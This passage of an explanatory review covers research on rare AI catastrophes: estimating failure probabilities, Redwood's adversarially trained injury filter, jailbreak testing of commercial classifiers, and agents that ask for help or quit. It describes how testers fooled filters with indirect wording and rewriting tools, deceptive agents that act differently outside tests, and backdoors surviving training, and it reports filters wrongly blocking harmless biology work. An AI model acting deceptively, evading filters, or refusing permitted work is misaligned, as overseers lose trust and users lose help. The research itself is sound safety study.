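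Kaneko's result doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or controls the randomness. It also assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, which developers searching for an unknown catastrophe don't have.

### Estimating catastrophes too rare to find

Developers may be able to estimate how likely a catastrophe is without finding one. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

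This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the same rare input tends to trigger all three, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times larger. ARC wants algorithms that can find such connections from the network's structure, even if the explanation is too complicated for people to understand.

ARC sees these estimates as a form of relaxed adversarial training and hopes they could expose deception. A deceptive agent will occasionally mistake a test for the real world. That may happen too rarely for any tester to see, but it would still make a catastrophe much more likely than with a benign agent, which would have to come up with a complicated harmful plan by accident.

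Experiments are far from this goal. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next word, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the word did better than methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity.

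Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest words. Their alternative uses the activity in the model's last layer and splits a rare event into more common steps. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance once the previous step has happened, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion. In their tests, which used only small models, this method often beat the strongest earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might for a catastrophe, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better.

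Researchers can study larger models if they ask an easier question, such as how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 sampled answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

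To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected the estimate for the change. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability one in 10,000, and the altered model with probability one in two. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. The estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would usually produce no harmful ones.

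Innocent changes to a request's wording could alter the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so these estimates don't carry over well from one wording to another. Angell and colleagues could still use their estimates for a set of requests to predict average and worst-case harm on new ones, but these predictions apply to similar requests and don't bound the harm on every input.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how likely a severe response is across a specified range of prompts. The method worked on ten open models and on commercial models that the researchers could access only through prompts. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were practical, but nobody has confirmed its accuracy for much rarer events.

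Any such estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹² in training and a change in the world makes its trigger a million times more common, the probability rises to 10⁻⁶. A developer would have to estimate the risk for many possible distributions, or let an adversary choose the worst one.

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. For networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect using a similar amount of computation, with an error below 30%.

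The algorithm relies on the weights being random, and training makes them much less random. A random network also has no harmful plan to discover. ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Christiano estimated about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

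## A story filter trained against human attackers

While ARC's methods still work best on untrained networks, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on working language models. Christiano proposed the project, and its design closely follows his model of learning with catastrophes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A catastrophe is any new sentence in which a person or animal is injured or an existing injury gets worse.

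The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but ordinary people can recognize them and small models can do the task fairly well. Paid contractors labelled examples during training, acting as the oracle.

### A filter that rejects anything doubtful

The system's generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposes the next sentence. Its filter, a separate network with 304 million parameters, estimates the probability that the proposed sentence contains an injury. Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version of the filter on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. Examples that contractors were unsure about counted as injurious.

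If the filter's estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator writes another. The final filter's threshold was 0.18%, so it would reject a sentence it rated 99.5% likely to be harmless. At this setting, it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

The threshold could be this strict because rejecting a sentence reduces only the system's usefulness, not its safety. The filter rejected between 50% and 60% of proposals. At 55%, the system needs an average of 1 / (1 − 0.55), or about 2.2, drafts for each sentence it delivers. When contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, counting a tie as half, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. For 13 of 5,000 story openings, the filter rejected all 100 drafts and the system returned a blank.

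A blank output is a pure case of safe incompetence, but it is safe only because a missing sentence hurts nobody. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds may be a bigger drawback in open-ended tasks than in continuing a story.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

Ziegler and colleagues then collected examples that fooled the filter, in three rounds:

1. **Unaided writing.** Contractors wrote story openings and continuations themselves, trying to describe an injury that the filter would score below 5%. This produced 1,492 examples.
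2. **Paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the filter. This produced 12,514 examples.
3. **Tool-assisted rewriting.** Contractors edited existing injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. If they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. This produced 4,904 examples.

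Contractors labelled the examples from each round, since many turned out not to contain an injury. The researchers then trained a new filter on everything collected so far. They removed ordinary examples to keep the total the same, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

Many successful attacks were indirect. In one, a character looks down after a practice sword fight and sees his trouser leg darkening from the inside. The reader has to infer that he is bleeding.

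### Harder to attack, no safer on ordinary stories

Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the first filter and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 31 to 67 minutes. Attacks that worked on the final filter usually worked on the earlier ones too, which suggests that retraining fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder to one researcher, who rated ten per filter without knowing which filter each had fooled.

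To measure performance on ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries:

| Filter | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated injuries per million delivered sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attacks | 2 | 30 | 0 to 70 |
| After unaided attacks | 3 | 49 | 0 to 100 |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 34 | 0 to 80 |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 22 | 0 to 56 |

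The estimates follow roughly from

injuries among delivered sentences ≈ (share of proposals with injuries × share of those missed) / share of proposals accepted

For the first filter, this gives 0.0245 × (2/2,447) / 0.73, or about 27 per million. The published estimate of 30 also accounts for story openings that need many drafts, since the filter can make a mistake on each draft.

Without a filter, about 24,000 sentences per million contained an injury. The first filter reduced injuries by a factor of about 800, before any adversarial training. Nearly all the safety on ordinary stories came from this basic filter and its strict threshold. The attacks and retraining made the filter harder to fool on purpose but had no detectable effect on its performance with ordinary stories.

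### The reassessment

In September 2022 Ziegler published a more cautious account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the name dmz. The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, but had fallen well short. They also regretted the positive tone of their first announcement.

After finishing the paper, a member of the team used the rewriting tool to look for a blatant failure and in about 40 minutes found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, below even the strict threshold. The generator would have been very unlikely to write it, but Ziegler and colleagues had deliberately allowed such attacks. They expect that a future system with bad aims might try to write whatever a filter would let through.

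Ziegler's reassessment gives several reasons for the weak result. The filter was too small to learn much from the attacks. Even at an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of unseen tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline injuries, which left the filter few blatant ones to learn from. The team also updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same tricks.

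Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognize the style of the attacks. If so, the doubled attack times overstate how much safer the filter became, because an attacker with a different style might not need twice as long.

A commenter found that GPT-3 could spot the exploding eyes when prompted to go through the text step by step. One of the paper's authors replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. A fair test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools.

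The filter's mistakes were also benign failures. It let injuries through because it did not understand the text, so a larger model might do better without anyone learning how to prevent malign failures. Ziegler therefore proposed changing the task so that a catastrophe requires skill. For example, only vivid descriptions of injuries would count, and the researchers would train the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would almost never describe an injury vividly by accident, and one skilled enough to do so should also be able to learn not to. This task is much closer to Christiano's narrower aim of preventing only malign failures.

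### Why very low failure rates are hard to establish

The intervals in the table are wide because the filters missed so few injuries. The best and worst filters differed by one sentence. Researchers would need to label roughly four million random sentences from each system to reliably tell a failure rate of 0.003% from one of 0.002%.

A perfect test result also leaves room for many failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

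p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Small tests can even rank models in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues compared a Llama model with a Qwen model on harmful requests. The Llama model looked safer in small samples, but the Qwen model looked safer once they had drawn about 1,000 answers per request.

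Developers can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a bad response, even if it had not produced one yet. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst prompts, and they found that the probability for the worst prompt tends to grow in a regular way:

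−log p(n) ≈ C / nᵏ

Here p(n) is the probability of a bad response to the worst of n prompts, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts (a probability of about 0.2%) and 1.78 for 100,000 (about 1.7%). A model that looked almost perfectly safe in a small test would then fail fairly often on the worst of 100,000 prompts.

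Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

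### Attacks on internal activations

Redwood's contractors could attack the filter only with text they could write. Latent adversarial training removes this restriction by attacking the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A program changes these numbers, within a set limit, to make bad behaviour as likely as possible, and training teaches the network to behave well despite the changes.

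Like relaxed adversarial training, the method is meant to cover inputs that nobody can write, because a program might still push the agent into the internal state that such an input would cause. However, the program may also produce states that no real input would cause, and reaching the dangerous state may take a larger change than the method allows.

The fault may also survive training on ordinary inputs. Researchers reported in 2024 that adversarial training could fail to remove a bad behaviour planted in a language model and instead make it harder to detect.

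### Filters on commercial models

AI companies now use filters to stop people from getting dangerous help from their models. This task differs from Redwood's because the harmful intent is the user's rather than the model's, but the tradeoff between safety and usefulness is the same.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples, using written rules about what to allow and block. The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

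A later version flagged fewer requests and used less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations that takes very little computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation, and the two scores together determine whether to block the response. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checked everything.

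To test its security, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of the questions. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older system. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but this difference could be luck. At the old rate, 198,000 independent attempts would reveal about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

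The result also depends on who attacks. Paid testers attacking an intermediate version of the system found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside that programme did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a filter detects a request about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and most of biology, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in an outside contest of more than 1,000 hours found no general way around the filters, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses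 them on a large scale.

The substitution is designed to lower competence in dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic's assessment, Fable 5 with its filters performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker model that takes over, and scores far higher without them. The user still gets an answer, whereas Redwood's system returned a blank.

In biology, the filters initially blocked almost everything, including harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that innocent requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Christiano expected this commercial pressure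 to work against safe but less useful agents.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on more detailed rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced substitutions in biology by about 85%. A filter can raise fewer false alarms by getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or by becoming more permissive. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the first and says that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses.

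## An imitator that asks for help when unsure

When a learned agent is unsure, it can ask the demonstrator, the person it learned from, to decide, instead of returning a blank or passing the request to a weaker model. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that does this, and proved that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts instead. Unlike DAgger, this imitator has no separate training phase. It starts with no information about the demonstrator, asks for help often at first, and asks less as it learns.

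### How the imitator decides whether to ask

The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation, and each has a weight, the imitator's current probability that this model is the true one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts, so it can't become more confident by watching itself.

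At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and selects a leading set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The developers choose α, a small number.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

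Suppose the table-clearing robot finds a box of pills and can either leave it or put it on a shelf. Its three leading models of the family friend who trained it disagree:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Put it on a shelf | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.2, so the robot asks with probability 0.8. If the models instead gave 0.9, 0.88 and 0.91 for leaving the box, the lowest probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.09, and the robot would ask with probability 0.03.

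The friend's answers reduce the disagreement between the models. Suppose the three models in the table start with equal weights, α is 0.01, and the friend leaves the box both times the robot asks. The weights are then proportional to 0.9², 0.8² and 0.1², which gives model C about 0.7% of the total. This is below the 1% required, so model C drops out of the leading set. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.8 and 0.1, so the chance of asking falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Model C can return if later answers favour it.

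Using the lowest probability makes the imitator cautious. As long as the true model is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. If the friend would never throw the pills out, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the robot never does it on its own either.

The robot and the friend together don't behave exactly as the friend would alone. Suppose model A in the table is true. The robot puts the box on the shelf by itself with probability 0.1. It also asks with probability 0.8, and the friend then chooses the shelf a tenth of the time, which adds 0.08. The total is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the friend alone. In general, if the robot asks with probability θ, the total for any action is at most (1 + θ) times the friend's probability, so the difference shrinks as the robot asks less.

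### What Cohen and colleagues proved

Let w be the starting weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions, and θₜ the chance of asking at step t. The theorem on limited querying is

expected sum over all t of θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum on the left runs over infinitely many steps, so it can be finite only if asking becomes rare, though asking never has to stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would keep asking forever.

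This theorem alone is not enough, because an imitator that never asked would also satisfy it. Another theorem concerns whether the imitator keeps taking the true model seriously:

probability that the true model is always in the leading set ≥ 1 − α/w

If w is 1/3 and α is 1/300, this probability is at least 99%. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

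The theorem that matters most for safety concerns unlikely events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let q be the probability that it happens with the imitator acting and the true model always in the leading set. A step in the proof gives the bound in a fairly simple form:

q ≤ p · exp((t²s/q)^(1/3))

If p goes to zero, q does too, and if p is exactly zero, so is q. Adding α/w to the bound covers runs in which the true model drops out. The event can be anything, so the theorem covers both a robot that smashes a glass through clumsiness and one that throws out the pills on purpose. The theorem also needs no limit on how bad the event is, whereas the earlier bounds for cloning assume a limit on how bad each step can be.

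The guarantee does not rule out harm that the demonstrator often causes. It requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A toddler who grabs at the robot's arm but never at the friend's would break this condition.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator works at an expensive travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each feature, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 3¹² = 531,441 possible models.

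A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. So a client that always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without a star.

The simulation ran for 32,768 steps with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, no client ever quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. That is 1.5% of all steps but about 4% of the roughly 12,300 actual recommendations, because on most steps no client needed a restaurant.

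The imitator remained cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, its leading models' probabilities for a particular recommendation for the second client still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

### Why the simulation does better than the proof

The theorem on limited querying guarantees almost nothing in this example. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks at every step.

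The bounds are weak even for the robot with three models and two actions. With w = 1/3 and α = 1/300, s is about 4.5 billion. A robot that made one decision per second could ask for help every time for more than 140 years without breaking the bound. The bound on unlikely events is even weaker. Over 1,000 steps, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would have less than about a 1 in 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰ chance of causing.

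Making α smaller improves the chance of keeping the true model but raises the limit on asking. If developers hold that chance fixed, the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the true model's starting weight, so halving w multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first. If each action ruled out half of the remaining models, 20 actions would raise the true model's weight about a million times. The same period would barely help if nearly all the models predicted the same actions at first.

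A larger problem is that the list of models has to include an exact model of the demonstrator. The travel agency was set up so that it did. In theory, the list can include every computer program that runs in a reasonable time, with longer programs starting at lower weights, but nobody could run that many programs. A practical list would be much shorter and would probably contain only approximations of a real person.

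The imitator judges its uncertainty by how much its models disagree, which works only if at least one leading model is right. Suppose every model of the family friend treats small objects on the table as scraps, because none can represent the difference between pills and crumbs. They all predict that the friend would put the box in the bin, so the robot throws it out without asking. Cohen and colleagues think a close approximation of the demonstrator might be enough to keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

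### Scoring an agent by its chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take a different approach that doesn't require weighing up every possible model of the world. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. At each step, the agent's payoff μₜ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Its score is the product of these payoffs:

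chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a high average payoff, 0.999, but its chance of getting through every step safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. The usual standard in learning theory is only that average regret per step approaches zero, which would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rarer.

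The agent never sees its payoffs, because people can usually observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way of applying an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ is one where the mentor has already answered, then using the answer from x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

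L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is probably almost as safe for a similar spot of 3 mm.

### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues proved that even with this assumption, no agent can succeed in every environment. If an agent's rate of asking falls to zero over time, there are environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe there.

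The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and the agent can't infer which one from the right actions in other sections. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because local generalization limits how much safety can change within a small section. But the agent keeps meeting sections it has never asked about, and the small dangers add up.

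Suppose an agent faces a million steps and 10,000 sections, with L = 1 and situations described by a single number between 0 and 1. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. In the rest it can only guess, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly exp(−450,000/40,000), or about one in 77,000.

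### Acting only near familiar situations

The result is much better if the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use standard measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the possible rules can produce every combination of answers. Suppose a doctor operates on every spot larger than some unknown size. No such rule operates on a small spot and leaves a larger one alone, so the VC dimension is 1. For the patchwork of sections in the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

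If the VC dimension is finite and new situations don't cluster too tightly, the agent can succeed. It can also succeed against any sequence of situations if the rules satisfy a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension. At each step it works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and occasionally asks the mentor at random, then lowers the weights of the rules that would have answered differently.
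2. Otherwise, it picks a rule in proportion to the weights and notes which action that rule recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If this situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks, follows the mentor's answer and stores it.

The robot should compare its situation only with those in which the mentor took the same action. If a rule would have the robot throw out a pill box, the robot looks for the most similar object that the mentor has thrown out. The closest match may be a crumpled napkin, which is not very similar, so the robot asks for help. Having seen the mentor leave many similar boxes alone doesn't count as support for throwing this one out.

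The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that, with both in place, total regret and the rate of asking for help approach zero as the number of steps grows. They don't need prior weights over possible worlds, but like Cohen and colleagues, they assume the mentor's rule is among the candidates.

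### Environments that can't be undone

The agent in that model tries only to avoid catastrophe and has no other task. It is also compared with the mentor only in situations the agent reaches. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its agent has to earn rewards in an environment that never resets and where some actions can't be undone.

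Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors. Every later step earns a reward of 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. An agent that can learn only by trying has no way to tell which door is which. Under some measures of regret, the agent would count as a success even behind the wrong door, because nothing it could do there would improve its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choice, so an agent that chose the wrong door has a regret of T − 1 after T steps.

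The proof has three stages. Plaut and colleagues first take a learning method that receives the right answer at every step and convert it into one that asks only at some steps. They then add the similarity test, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they show that any agent with a good enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The last stage works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. They can therefore choose a definition that includes drifting into worse situations than the mentor would reach.

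Over T steps, both the total regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and a logarithm in the regret, where n is how many numbers describe each situation. The share of steps on which the agent asks therefore shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). If one number is enough, a million steps bring this factor down to about 3%. With ten numbers it is still about 53%. With the 960 pixels of ALVINN's camera image, halving it would take 2¹⁹²² steps.

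Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of asking barely falls when n is large, and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded demonstrations so that the mentor wouldn't have to cover every kind of situation. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations. Camera images of a pill box and a matchbox may be very similar, even though the right actions are completely different.

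### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut's research agenda turns these ideas into the practical problems of detecting when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation and deciding what it should do then. The CoinRun agent is a natural test because its training gave it no way to tell whether the goal was the coin or the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an early experiment in which the agent could ask for help when the coin had moved. The experiment recorded the percentage of steps on which the agent asked, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies too much between applications to set a single price.

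In a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level as soon as the agent asked for help. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to ask with a baseline that called the mentor at the start of randomly chosen levels. One of the two best methods asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game.

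The fixed chance works because an agent that has missed the coin usually takes longer to finish. With a 1% chance per step, the agent asks in about 39% of levels that would last 50 steps and about 95% of those that would last 300. This helps in CoinRun because running past the coin does no harm. A fixed chance would be much less useful for a robot that throws out the pills in the first minute. Plaut proposes a harder version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent.

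More sophisticated detectors did no better than the random baseline. One used an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement is treated as a sign of uncertainty, much as in Cohen and colleagues' imitator. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking for help when an ensemble disagreed made an imitator more robust. But in CoinRun, networks trained on levels with the coin at the far right may all learn to run right, so they would agree on the wrong action. Plaut suspects that moving a small coin is a subtler change than most detectors are designed for. The detectors' failure is a serious problem for the theory, because its guarantees depend on recognizing this kind of unfamiliar situation.

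### Language models that stop a risky task

Language models produce a probability for each possible next word, and a low probability could signal doubt. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Models trained for conversation were badly calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 90% probability were not right 90% of the time. But answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. If a model always gave its right answers a probability of 90% and its wrong ones 80%, asking for help below 85% would catch every mistake, even if both numbers were misleading.

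Multiple-choice questions are very different from work that takes many steps and affects other people. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important information. In one, a user wants to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but it isn't clear which Alice Smith.

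The researchers ran 12 models with three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention stopping, and another told the model that it could quit at any time. A third said that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. When a model quit, it ended the task and explained its concerns to the user. Another language model scored every attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are some of the results with the detailed instructions:

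| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.3% | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

On average, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17, so most models seem to need a reason to stop as well as permission. The Llama models almost never quit and gained little.

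Bonagiri and colleagues infer that models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for Claude 4 Sonnet, which quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and was about as helpful as before. But its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so there was little helpfulness to lose. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than the others from the start and rarely quit, which suggests a more competent agent needs to quit less often.

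The experiment doesn't separate quitting from caution in general, because none of the instructions asked the models to be careful without mentioning quitting. It used one set of tasks, and Qwen 3 32B, which scored the answers, was also one of the models tested. Plaut co-authored both this study and the CoinRun experiments, so the approach would benefit from tests by other groups.

### When nobody can answer in time

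Asking works only if someone answers before the imitator has to act. A surgeon supervising a robot may be able to take over within seconds, but a driver who has been reading may not. There can also be too many questions to answer. If a million household robots each made a thousand decisions a day and asked about 1.5% of them, as the travel-agency imitator did, they would ask 15 million questions daily. If each person answered one question a minute for eight hours a day, it would take 31,250 people to answer them all.

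Plaut argues that agents doing high-stakes work should have at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead companies to use them unsupervised anyway. So he also studies agents that take a safe default action, either while waiting for help or instead of asking for it.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) analyse an agent with no mentor. At each step, it can follow the policy it learned in training or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training and that the reward changes only gradually with this distance. It doesn't know how well its policy works in unfamiliar situations, and it can't find out by abstaining.

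Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut proved that this can lead to an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. Their own algorithm always abstains beyond a distance limit. Within the limit, it divides the possible situations into small boxes and follows its policy in each box until the results show that this is harmful. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it is about 14 for a run of a million. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, the agent can lose only about 14 points in a single step, which is small when averaged over a long run.

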